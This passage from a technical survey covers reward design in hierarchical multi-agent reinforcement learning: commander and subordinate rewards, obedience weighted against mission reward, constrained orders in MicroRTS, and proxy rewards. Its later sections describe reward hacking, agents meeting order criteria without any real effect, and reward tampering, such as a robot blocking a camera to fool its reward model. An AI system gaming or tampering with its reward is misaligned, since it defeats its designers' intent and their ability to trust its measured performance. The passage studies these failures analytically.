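Even when the subordinates are frozen, the designer has to choose a reward for the commander. The first air-combat paper uses a heavily shaped one. The commander gains 1 when its aircraft defeats an opponent, loses 1 when the aircraft is destroyed and loses 2 when it leaves the map. It also gains 0.1 whenever its order suits the situation by a rule the designers wrote, and loses 0.1 for naming an opponent that is no longer active.

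These small bonuses can add up to more than the reward for defeating an opponent. In an episode of 500 steps with a new order every 10 steps, the commander gives each aircraft about 50 orders. At the paper's discount factor of 0.95, bonuses for all 50 would be worth about 1.8 in total at the start of the episode. The bonus isn't potential-based, so it could in principle change which orders are best.

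In practice, the bonus did little harm. When the commander decided for one aircraft at a time, the bonus raised the win rate in all four versions tested. The best version went from 55.9% to 63.7%, but the two that observed three opponents gained less than 1 point each. With a central commander for all aircraft, the bonus lowered the win rate by 1.5 and 0.9 points in two versions and raised it by 4.4 and 6.1 points in the other two. The paper concludes that the bonus did not help a central commander, which is hard to reconcile with those two gains. Each win rate comes from 1,000 episodes, so differences of about 2 points could easily be due to chance.

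The follow-up paper drops these bonuses. Its commander receives between 1 and 5 for a defeated opponent and loses 5 when its aircraft crashes or is destroyed. This system won 90% of three-against-three engagements, while agents trained without a hierarchy won none. The two papers use different simulators, opponents and low-level policies, so this result isn't evidence that the simpler reward is better. The agents without a hierarchy also lacked pre-trained manoeuvres and a curriculum of gradually harder opponents, so their failure doesn't show how much the commander contributed.

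### Rewarding managers through their workers

HiMPo, the method of Marzi and colleagues, has up to three levels and trains them all together. When the top manager sends an order to a sub-manager, the reward for that order is the average of what the sub-manager's workers earn from the environment while the order lasts. If three workers earn 4, 6 and 2, the manager's reward is 4. The method uses the average instead of the total because workers can move between groups, and a total would make an order look better when the group is larger.

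The workers' reward, the advantage of the level above, acts much like an automatic exit bonus. Suppose the commander expects a trip of 12 steps and correctly estimates that the goal is 9 steps from the near door and 3 from the far one. Without discounting, the advantages are

$$\text{near door: } -3 - 9 + 12 = 0, \qquad \text{far door: } -5 - 3 + 12 = 4.$$

The subordinate now has a reason to use the far door, although its order is still to leave the room. Nobody has to set the bonus by hand, but the commander's estimates must be accurate, and the subordinate's reward again depends on where the goal is.

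The sub-managers need a more specific reward than a share of the top manager's advantage. In the task where robots explore a grid, each sub-manager gives its workers new orders twice for every order from the top. With three workers, all six orders would earn the same share. Marzi and colleagues therefore add the reward that each worker earned while carrying out its order. The table shows the average returns when they removed this added reward or changed the hierarchy.

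| Version | 3 robots | 5 robots | 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66 | 102 | 121 |
| Sub-managers without the worker's own earnings | 33 | 52 | 67 |
| Groups fixed at the start of the episode | 51 | 80 | 82 |
| One manager and no sub-managers | 59 | 78 | 96 |

When the middle level's reward no longer included the reward the worker collected, returns fell by almost half, far more than the variation between runs. Hiding the environment's reward from the workers made little difference in this task, so the middle level needed direct feedback more than the bottom level did. Three levels did better than two only if the groups changed as the robots moved.

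Marzi and colleagues prove that the reward at each level agrees with the overall objective if the other levels stay fixed while that level learns. For the lower levels, they also assume discount factors close to 1 and orders that don't last too long. In practice they train all levels at once, citing earlier experiments in which this did no harm.

The proof's objective is also the agents' own return from the environment, which may differ from the team objective. The two-level version maximises each worker's return separately. With the scouts' own rewards of 3 at A and 2 at B, the manager would learn to send both scouts to A, because those rewards omit the value of covering both sites.

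### An upper level without orders

Eckel and Meeß (2026), in *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the commander with critics that exist only during training. Each agent has a local critic that learns from the agent's individual reward. Each group shares a "lead critic" that learns from a group reward or the sum of the individual ones. The algorithm updates an agent's policy with the local critic, has the new policy choose an action again, and then updates the policy with the lead critic. Averaging the two updates instead made learning slower and less stable.

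In one test, eight drones had to escort a moving target for up to 200 steps. Each drone's reward was between −1 and 0 per step, and a collision ended the episode with a large penalty for the drone that collided. Eckel and Meeß lowered this penalty from 500 to 320 to make crashing early more attractive. If one drone crashes immediately, the team's total is about −320, or −40 per drone. Finishing the episode is better only if the drones average more than −0.2 per step, which is difficult early in training. A baseline trained only on the team reward soon learned to end episodes early.

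The individual reward made the trap easy to avoid. A drone's penalty is at most 200 for finishing the episode and 320 for crashing, so a drone never gains by crashing. The method with both kinds of critic still performed strongly. It also did better than agents with only local critics on the escort and surveillance tasks, even with the same simple policy network as the baselines, so the more elaborate network cannot explain the whole advantage.

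Scouts trained with both critics may still learn behaviour that conflicts with the team objective. If both scouts are at A, the local critic scores staying $3 - 2 = 1$ higher than moving to B, while the lead critic scores one scout's move to B $7 - 2 = 5$ higher than staying. If each critic's influence is proportional to these differences, the lead critic has more influence and one scout can learn to go to B, but a larger individual reward for A could reverse this. The upper level gives no orders, so the scouts would have to keep the division of labour they learned in training, even if the mission later required the opposite one.

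## Weighing obedience against the mission

If the commander sends both scouts to A and their only reward is for obeying, both go to A and $G$ is 2. The commander can rely on such scouts, but they also carry out its bad orders. Adding the mission's reward to the scouts' own gives one of them a reason to go to B, which raises $G$ to 7. This added reward may also lead a scout to ignore good orders, because the scout usually knows less than the commander.

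Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse this trade-off for a robot that takes orders from a person. The person knows which outcomes are valuable but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot has to estimate the person's preferences from earlier orders. Its *autonomy advantage* is the average extra reward it gets by making its own choice:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's choice}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big].$$

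The difference is 0 whenever the robot obeys, so a robot that always obeys can never improve on its orders. A robot that reasons from a correct model of the person gains by disobeying some orders, unless the person never gives a poor one. But a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about disobeys too often, and it can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of obedience as long as such models are imperfect.

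### Adding the two rewards together

The simplest compromise is a weighted sum. FeUdal Networks, the 2017 design with one manager and one worker, made this approach well known. Dayan and Hinton had hidden the environment's reward from the lower levels entirely. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let the worker keep it and train the worker to maximise

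$$R_t + \alpha R^I_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the return from the environment, $R^I_t$ is the return from a bonus for following orders, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus at each step is the average match between the directions of the last ten orders and the changes of state that followed them, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the Atari games, Vezhnevets and colleagues also limited the game's reward to this range. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the largest possible game reward is therefore worth two steps of perfect obedience.

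To see what $\alpha$ does, suppose scout 1 receives $G$, plus $\alpha$ if it goes to the ordered site, and scout 2 always obeys.

| Orders to scouts 1 and 2 | Scout 1 obeys | Scout 1 disobeys | When scout 1 prefers to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A (poor) | $2 + \alpha$ | 7 | $\alpha$ above 5 |
| A, B (good) | $7 + \alpha$ | 0 | always |

If scout 1 could see both orders, any $\alpha$ below 5 would make it disobey the poor order and follow the good one. But scout 1 sees only its own order, which is A in both rows, so no value of $\alpha$ makes it disobey only the poor orders. Suppose three out of four orders that send it to A also send scout 2 there. Obeying then earns an average of $3.25 + \alpha$ and disobeying earns 5.25. With $\alpha = 1$, scout 1 disobeys every order to go to A, including the good ones, and with $\alpha = 3$ it obeys them all, including the poor ones.

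The right $\alpha$ also changes as the commander learns. If only half of these orders are poor, obeying earns $4.5 + \alpha$ and disobeying 3.5, so scout 1 obeys even without a bonus. (Letting both scouts see both orders would create a new difficulty. If both disobeyed the poor order, they would meet at B and $G$ would be 0.)

A low $\alpha$ can also change what an order means. Suppose scout 1 has learned to go to B whenever its order is A. The commander, which learns from $G$, finds that sending "A" to both scouts earns 7 and keeps doing it. Scout 1 gains nothing by obeying as long as $\alpha$ is below 5. The team gets the best possible result, but anyone who reads the orders will expect scout 1 at A. If the designer later replaces scout 1 with an obedient scout, $G$ drops to 2.

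Convergence proofs do not rule this out. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) presents a framework that lets the designer mix the environment's reward into the worker's, and proves that a manager and a worker that learn together can converge to a Nash equilibrium. However, the reversed order is also an equilibrium.

Vezhnevets and colleagues compared their full method with a worker trained on the order-following bonus alone. That worker did better than the other altered versions they tried, but worse than the full method. Marzi and colleagues found the opposite in the harder foraging tasks, where hiding the environment's reward helped a great deal. The results may differ because the environment's reward in the Atari games is the score that the whole system has to maximise, whereas in foraging it draws each agent toward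 a quick individual gain.

The best weight also varied from game to game. In Gravitar and Amidar, agents with a higher $\alpha$ tended to score higher, but in other games the best value could be below 1, the top of the range tested. Liu and colleagues varied the same balance in their delaying task but did not report the results. Designers still use the weighted sum. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026), a manager chooses between drones and ground carriers for each parcel, and the worker that picks the vehicle learns from the shared global reward plus a bonus for following the manager's choice or a penalty for going against it.

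### Setting a success rate instead of a weight

Finding good weights gets much harder when there are several requirements. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, then added requirements to stay out of lava and to keep some energy, each 99% of the time. The paper tested seven penalty weights for each requirement. With one requirement, many weights worked. With two, only 2 of 49 combinations gave an agent that met both and still did its main task well. With three, none of the 343 combinations did. A similar search for 16 orders would take $7^{16}$ training runs, or about 33 trillion.

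Roy and colleagues instead have the designer state how often each behaviour should occur, and the algorithm adjusts the weights during training. Xu, Wang and Wu later applied constraints to obedience in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has to win a strategy game while following a person's commands, even poor ones. It learns from human demonstrations what following a command looks like, so the measure of obedience is how closely the agent imitates people.

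In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) give each order an explicit test of success. They use MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which workers gather resources and construct buildings, and barracks produce Light, Heavy and Ranged fighting units. The commander, which they call the strategist, usually reconsiders its orders about every 150 time steps. The subordinate, or executor, is a single neural network that controls all the units.

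The commander always has four orders in force. They cover the economy, the type of army, the army's posture and the use of workers. There are 16 possible orders in all, which make 192 combinations. Each order has a criterion and a deadline:

- HEAVY succeeds if the executor produces at least three new fighting units and at least 75% of the new units are Heavy.
- OFFENSE succeeds if the army is in an attacking position at least half of the time.
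- HARASS succeeds if there is a worker in the opponent's half of the map for 40 checks in a row.

The executor should maximise its game reward $J_{\text{game}}$ while the success rate $\rho_c$ of every order $c$ is at least 0.8. Leenders and colleagues combine the two aims in a *Lagrangian*, a single formula with an adjustable weight $\lambda_c$, called a multiplier, for each order:

$$\mathcal{L} = J_{\text{game}} + \sum_c \lambda_c\,(\rho_c - 0.8).$$

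Training changes the policy to raise $\mathcal{L}$. It also raises an order's multiplier when that order's success rate is below 0.8, which makes obeying the order more important. When the rate is above 0.8, the multiplier falls and the executor can concentrate on winning.

A target of 0.8 lets a subordinate disobey up to one in five of its orders, however many of them are poor. Suppose scout 1 can see both orders and scout 2 always obeys. If one in five orders to scout 1 is poor, scout 1 can disobey every poor order, still meet the target and earn the team 7 each time. If three in four are poor, it has to follow 55 of the 75 poor orders in every hundred, and $G$ averages 4.25.

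In practice, Leenders and colleagues approximate the Lagrangian. The executor earns a game reward and a separate reward for each of the four orders in force, which pays for progress as well as for success. The algorithm computes an advantage from each of these five streams, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. It then rescales each stream by its own mean and standard deviation, an operation written $\mathcal{N}$, and adds them up:

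$$A = \mathcal{N}(A_{\text{game}}) + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \lambda_j\,\mathcal{N}(A_j),$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the multiplier of the order in force in category $j$. Without the rescaling, a stream with large rewards would dominate whatever its multiplier was. Suppose producing a Heavy unit has a rescaled advantage of −0.5 for the game and +1 for the order HEAVY, and no effect on the other streams. With a multiplier of 0.3 the total is −0.2, so the action becomes less likely. With a multiplier of 0.6 the total is +0.1, so it becomes more likely.

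After each round of training, the multiplier changes by a hundredth of the shortfall:

$$\lambda_c \leftarrow \lambda_c + 0.01\,(0.8 - \bar\rho_c),$$

where $\bar\rho_c$ is a smoothed success rate. The multiplier starts at 0.3 and always remains between 0.05 and 1. If an order succeeds half of the time, its multiplier rises by 0.003 per round and takes about 233 rounds to reach 1. The whole training run has about 8,370 rounds. A round with fewer than five completed attempts at an order leaves that order's multiplier unchanged.

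If the executor cannot yet carry out an order, the order's multiplier would stay near the maximum and draw training away from winning. Roy and colleagues had a related problem, in which multipliers grew large enough to make learning unstable, and rescaled them to keep them bounded. Leenders and colleagues add a guard that lowers an order's multiplier to 0.05 if the order stays below its target for 100 eligible rounds with its multiplier at 0.9 or more, and its success rate does not improve by more than 0.02. Normal updates resume once the rate has improved by more than 0.02. The guard therefore removes most of the pressure to learn an order when the executor is struggling with it, so improvement has to come from other sources, such as practice with other orders. No order was in this state at the end of training.

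### What the system won

Leenders and colleagues compared the whole system with a "flat" agent that had no commander, trained with the same algorithm, base network and amount of experience. The table shows win rates over 100 games against the four strongest opponents, excluding draws. For the last column, they gave the executor one fixed combination of orders for each opponent, which they had chosen in separate games.

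| Opponent | Met in training | Flat agent | Commander and executor | Executor with fixed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | no | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TMA | yes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| agent_sota | yes | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| obiBotKenobi | no | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The system did significantly better than the flat agent against three of these opponents, with no significant difference against TMA or the eight weaker ones. It also won 97 of 100 games against the flat agent itself.

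Fixed orders did about as well as the commander's adaptive ones, so the commander's ability to adapt does not explain these gains. One combination, GROW (train more workers) with a Light army, was close to the best choice against nearly every opponent. Leenders and colleagues attribute the improvement to training the executor under many different orders. The flat agent's games fit this explanation. Against RAISocketAI, it trained fewer than two fighting units per game and lost 98 of 100 games. It used the same approach against TMA and won every game by destroying the enemy's buildings with workers. An executor that must practise building several kinds of army is less likely to settle on such a narrow strategy.

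However, the experiment doesn't show that the constraints caused the improvement. The part of the executor's network that chooses which fighting units to produce receives direct training on the ordered type and a fixed push towards that type, and the flat agent has neither. Leenders and colleagues did not test a version without the constraints, or one with fixed weights like $\alpha$. They also evaluated both systems on a single map and trained each only once, so another training run could give different win rates.

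### Success without an effect

At the end of training, all 16 orders had success rates between 0.75 and 1.00, which would suggest that the executor was obedient. To check this, Leenders and colleagues froze the executor, removed the commander and gave the orders themselves. Every game began with the same orders. Midway through, they switched to either a reference set or the same set with one order changed, and compared the two games. The reference set called for no new workers, a Light army, a defensive posture and workers that stay with the economy. The test covered 134 games against three opponents.

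| Order tested | Success rate in training | Behaviour measured | Reference games | Games with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | 0.82 | new workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| HEAVY | 0.75 | Heavy share of new army | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| RANGED | 0.80 | Ranged share of new army | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| OFFENSE | 0.79 | army's position, from own base (0) to enemy base (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| HARASS | 0.79 | share of workers in enemy half | 0.109 | 0.088 |

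The HEAVY and RANGED orders changed the new army completely. The OFFENSE and HARASS orders had no detectable effect, and the measurements rule out an effect larger than 0.07 for either, although their success rates in training were as high as RANGED's and slightly higher than HEAVY's.

The executor followed some of its orders even when doing so lost the game. Against an opponent called coacAI, it won all 8 reference games and lost all 8 games in which the order was HEAVY. Although its training included the game reward, it did not learn to ignore this bad order. The push in the network towards the ordered unit type may have made disobedience difficult regardless of the reward.

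How can an order succeed 79% of the time and have no effect? Suppose scout 1 ignores its orders and goes to A in dry weather and to B in wet weather. If the commander happens to order A only in dry weather and B only in wet weather, both orders have a success rate of 100%. The success rate of an order to go to B is

$$\Pr(\text{scout goes to B} \mid \text{order B}),$$

averaged over the situations in which the commander gives that order. Its effect in a particular situation $s$ is a difference:

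$$\Pr(\text{scout goes to B} \mid \text{order B}, s) - \Pr(\text{scout goes to B} \mid \text{order A}, s).$$

For this scout the effect is 0 in any weather. To find that out, someone has to order B in dry weather.

Leenders and colleagues give an explanation of this kind for OFFENSE. The commander can order it only once there is an army, so most attempts come when the criterion is easy to meet. In mid-game positions that they set up with six units, the executor met the criterion in all 8 attempts, but its army advanced just as far under the other posture orders. The intervention games against coacAI tested the order soon after the opening, and the executor met the criterion in none of 8 attempts. Across all three opponents, it met the criterion in 3 of 23 attempts. In these games, the army was almost halfway to the enemy with or without the order, and it usually failed the test for an attacking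 position.

HARASS is different because the executor's normal play often satisfies it. The executor only has to have one worker in the enemy half, and it did so in 15 of 22 intervention games. In the reference games, about 11% of the workers were there, slightly more than in the games with the order. Leenders and colleagues give no success rate for the reference games, but these figures suggest that the rate would have been similar. The executor also meets the orders to defend and to keep workers at home when it simply plays to win.

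The multipliers could not correct this. At a success rate of 0.79, the multiplier for HARASS rises by 0.0001 per round, and it ended training at 0.06, close to the minimum. An order with no effect also gives the commander the same result as the default order, so the commander rarely chooses it. Late in training, OFFENSE appeared in only 3% of the commander's plans against coacAI, so there were few attempts from which to update its multiplier.

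The success rate can also be low when obedience is perfect. Against obiBotKenobi, every new fighting unit was Heavy, but HEAVY met its criterion in only 3 of 6 games because some games ended before its deadline.

Researchers studying communication between learning agents had already found a similar gap. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents whose messages predicted the senders' next actions but did not influence the receivers. Their proposed measure, the *causal influence of communication*, keeps the situation fixed, changes the message and records how the receiver's choice of action changes. Keeping the situation fixed matters because averaging over situations can also hide a real effect. If a message makes the receiver switch from A to B in half the situations and from B to A in the other half, the receiver's overall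 share of trips to B stays the same.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also tried an informal intervention in the submarine game Seaquest, giving the worker one fixed order for a whole episode and mapping where it steered. Different orders sent the submarine to different areas, and one made it surface for air. They designed the worker's network so that orders always enter into its choice of action, which makes an order hard to ignore but doesn't guarantee that the worker carries it out. The executor's network in MicroRTS has no such safeguard for posture and worker orders, so training can make it respond to OFFENSE and DEFENSE in the same way.

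Leenders and colleagues propose keeping the constraints but estimating obedience from paired games, in which the executor receives different orders in the same situation. They have not yet trained an executor this way. A designer would still have to decide how to treat an order such as keeping workers at home, which the executor does even without being told. The executor would get no credit for that order under the paired measure, even though it carries the order out.

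The two games in each pair also have to match until their orders differ. Against coacAI, all 40 pairs were identical until the orders changed. The other two opponents act randomly from the first step, and only 1 of 67 pairs against them reached the same position. Training on paired games against such opponents would require a simulator that can save a position and restart from it with a different order.

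## When the reward is a proxy for what the commander wants

The executor in MicroRTS could satisfy the order HARASS without changing what it did, because one worker in the enemy half is only a rough sign of harassment. A *proxy reward* is a measurable reward that stands in for what the designer or commander actually wants. An order-following reward is a proxy at the end of a chain of approximations:

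1. The commander, or the person it works for, wants something, such as knowing what happens at both sites.
2. The designer writes a team objective in code, such as 10 points for covering both sites.
3. The commander turns this objective into orders, such as "go to B".
4. The designer attaches a reward to each order, such as 4 points for being at the named site.
5. The training program computes this reward from the subordinate's observation, such as a position reading that matches site B.

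Each step can lose something, so a perfect score at the last step doesn't guarantee a good result at the first.

### Standing at a site without watching it

Suppose a site now counts as covered only if a scout watches it, and watching has a cost of 0.5. The commander sends scout 1 to A and scout 2 to B. Each scout receives 4 for being at its site, whether or not it watches, minus its own costs.

| What both scouts do | Scout 1's reward | Scout 2's reward | $G$ |
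|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go and stand there | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Go and watch | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 |

Each scout gets 0.5 more reward by not watching, so both learn to stand at their sites without watching, and $G$ is −3 when it could have been 6. Raising the reward for presence from 4 to 40 would not help, because a scout gets it whether or not it watches. If the designer leaves the penalty for watching out of the scouts' rewards, both behaviours get the same reward, and training produces one or the other by chance.

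The effect on the commander depends on where the mistake is. If the coded objective requires watching, the commander learns from the true $G$. Splitting the scouts gives −3, sending both to A gives −2, and keeping both at the base gives 0, so the commander learns to keep them there. The mission fails, but someone can notice. If the coded objective also counts presence alone, the commander records $10 - 3 = 7$ for every mission and keeps sending the scouts out, and nothing in its training data shows that the real result is −3.

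### When optimising a proxy can do harm

People often call this pattern *Goodhart's law*: a measure becomes a worse guide once someone optimises it. In reinforcement learning the usual name is *reward hacking*, and the scout that walked back and forth outside B to collect a shaping bonus was a simple case. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

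$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The scouts' rewards and $G$ meet this definition, since standing earns the scouts more than watching but gives a lower $G$. Leaving out the cost of watching doesn't remove the problem. Standing and watching then earn the same, but standing still earns more than staying at the base, while $G$ is 3 lower.

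Unhackability is weaker than the agreement that Wolpert and Tumer asked for, because it allows ties. The proxy can score two policies equally even when one is better for the team, as long as it never scores the worse one higher.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom is safe if the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe because cleaning it alone then scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values more.

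However, even the safe proxy fails if the robot can choose at random. If it cleans only the attic, and does so half of the time, it earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, it averages 0.4 under the proxy but 1.4 under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, if the agent can use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite set of policies, there is always some imperfect proxy that is unhackable, though it may not be the one the designer has.

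The theorem covers most of the local rewards in earlier sections, because the agents that learn from them usually use stochastic policies. But it only shows that a higher proxy reward *can* go with a worse result. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as a problem, even if training would never produce a policy like it.

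*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking closer to what worries designers. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. Suppose the base policy copies two human scouts, who both stay at the base half of the time and both go out and watch the other half. The sum of the scouts' rewards is then 0 or 4 and $G$ is correspondingly 0 or 6, so the two are perfectly correlated. Training on the proxy breaks the correlation because the scouts learn to be present without watching, and $G$ falls from an average of 3 to −3.

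*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense. The guarantee is useful but modest, since a repaired reward that led the scouts to an average of 3 would satisfy it even though they could get 6.

### Where the neglected work goes

The scouts neglect watching because it uses resources without increasing their reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, the agent's proxy depends on fewer than $L$ of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. If the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources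 to increase an attribute in the proxy, and gain more reward.

For example, suppose a patrol robot has four duties and gets a score of at least 0 on each. The squares of the four scores can't sum to more than 100, and the robot's value to the team is the sum of the scores. The best plan scores 5 on each duty, for a total of 20. If the robot's reward counts only two of the duties, it scores about 7.1 on each of those and 0 on the others, for a total of about 14.1.

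The loss here has a limit because the neglected duties cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit if an attribute missing from the reward can fall far enough and further gains on the others eventually stop being worth the resources they use. But the result holds only if the agent can trade one attribute for another. If the scouts' cameras ran all the time without using any resources, leaving watching out of the reward would do no harm.

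The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom had already studied this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a scout has 10 hours to divide between covering ground and watching, and its value to the team is the product of the hours spent on each. An even split is worth $5 \times 5 = 25$. If the commander rewards only the hours spent covering ground, the scout spends all 10 hours on that, which is worth $10 \times 0 = 0$. A smaller reward per hour has the same effect.

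When effort on one task only partly replaces effort on the other, some payment can still be worthwhile. If the measurement is exact, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose $B_1$ is 3 and the fraction is 1/2. If $B_2$ is 2, the best rate is $3 - 1 = 2$. If $B_2$ is 6, the best rate is 0, and if $B_2$ is higher still, the employer should penalise the measured task even though it is useful.

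Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage is often best, and that paying for measured output may work especially badly in large hierarchies, where people can neglect team efforts for their own projects. The fixed wage does not carry over well to learning agents, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers will do some work without extra pay and will follow the employer's wishes when they don't mind which task they do. A scout that gets the same reward whatever it does has no signal to learn from.

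Their advice on dividing up jobs applies better here. They find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. One machine could carry a camera to the site and learn from a local reward for its position, while another points the camera and learns from $G$. Because the first machine isn't responsible for watching the site, its local reward can't lead it to neglect that task.

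### Effects on other agents

A local reward can omit an agent's effects on other agents, as in the winner-takes-all foraging tasks, where weaker agents received no reward for helping stronger ones.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a related failure in simulated traffic. In these experiments, the best known on proxy rewards, the researchers trained agents on nine proxies in four simulated environments. In one environment, a single learned policy controls some of the cars on a motorway and its slip road. The policy observes each car it controls and the cars directly in front of and behind that car. The true objective includes short journeys for everybody, but one of the proxies rewards a high average speed instead.

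Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop their own cars on the slip road. Stopping can raise the average speed, which was the proxy. Suppose ten cars all drive at 20 metres per second if the tenth merges. If it stops instead, the other nine drive at 25 and the average across all ten rises to 22.5, but the tenth car never arrives. Another proxy measured speeds only near the merge, so it left out delays elsewhere, and it led to a similar sudden drop in the true reward.

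For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain network size. A designer who tests small subordinates can therefore miss a failure that appears in larger ones. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even in the trained agents. In a simulated epidemic, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, but the true reward fell slightly.

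Later experiments found similar gaps between the reward and what the commander wants in systems with orders. The escape bonus did not help aircraft survive, and MicroRTS orders could count as successful without having any effect. These failures are less dramatic than cars failing to merge, but they matter more for hierarchies because the commander relies on its orders working.

### Observations that the agent can alter

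An agent can often change the observations that determine its local reward. Suppose the designer notices that the scouts aren't watching and gives each scout a reward of 1 whenever its camera is on. Watching properly carries a penalty of 0.5, but filming the ground carries a penalty of only 0.1. The scout learns to film the ground, and raising the reward to 10 would not change this because the scout would get the 10 either way.

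Skalse and colleagues recount a well-known example in which a robot had to grasp an object while people judged its progress through a camera. The robot learned to fool the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite the clearest case in a hierarchy, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Neither case involves a hierarchy of learning agents, so they show how the failure works but not how common it would be in such a hierarchy.

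Researchers call it *reward tampering* when an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward could in principle penalise all tampering if its effects show up in the state. This is harder with a local reward, because the effects would have to show up in the agent's own observation, which the agent may have altered. A sensor that the scout can't reach, such as a fixed camera at the site, gives more protection, but a reward that relies on it is no longer local.

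### Orders that leave out context

The order "go to B" leaves out why the commander wants somebody there. A person would probably understand that a scout at B should keep watch. A learning agent does only what its reward encourages, and it may observe too little to work out the commander's purpose.

Pan and colleagues mention a game of hide-and-seek with three to six agents. The designers wanted the hiders to stay in the play area but had not included a penalty for leaving it, so the hiders learned to run away from the seekers forever. In that game the reward left out part of what the designers wanted, whereas in MicroRTS the order HEAVY did not allow for the opponent, and the executor followed it even when that lost the game. The researchers chose that order, so the result shows what happens when a subordinate follows a bad order, not that a trained commander would give it.

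More detailed orders help only if the commander can express the missing detail and the designer can measure it. In room clearance, a soldier's position was enough to check whether it was waiting at the door as ordered, but checking an order to watch B would require a way to measure watching.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer who cannot measure everything might instead have the agent consider what the reward was meant to achieve. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in light of the environment the designer had in mind. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If $\tilde r$ is the stated reward and $r^*$ the true one,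 then

$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r^*)\,P(r^*).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that a designer who wants $r^*$ would write $\tilde r$. It is high if an agent trained on $\tilde r$ would earn high reward under $r^*$ in the training environment.

Suppose the scouts trained with cameras that always ran, without penalty. A reward for presence would then have worked equally well for a designer who cared only about presence and for one who wanted the scouts to watch. If both goals were equally likely at first, they still are. Now suppose the scouts move to a place where watching is optional and carries a penalty of 0.5.

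| What both scouts do | $G$ if presence is enough | $G$ if only watched sites count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and stand there | 7 | −3 | 2 |
| Go and watch | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The scouts should watch. They lose 1 if presence was enough and gain 9 if it wasn't.

The method works here because the gap between presence and watching is new. If watching was already optional in training and the designer overlooked this, the method can make matters worse. It assumes that a designer who wanted watched sites would have noticed that the presence reward led to −3, so it treats the choice of that reward as evidence that watching doesn't matter. Suppose a designer would choose the presence reward 90% of the time if presence were enough and 5% of the time if it weren't. The probability that presence is enough then rises from 50% to about 95%. Standing now has an average value of about 6.5, compared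 with 6 for watching, so the scouts stand.

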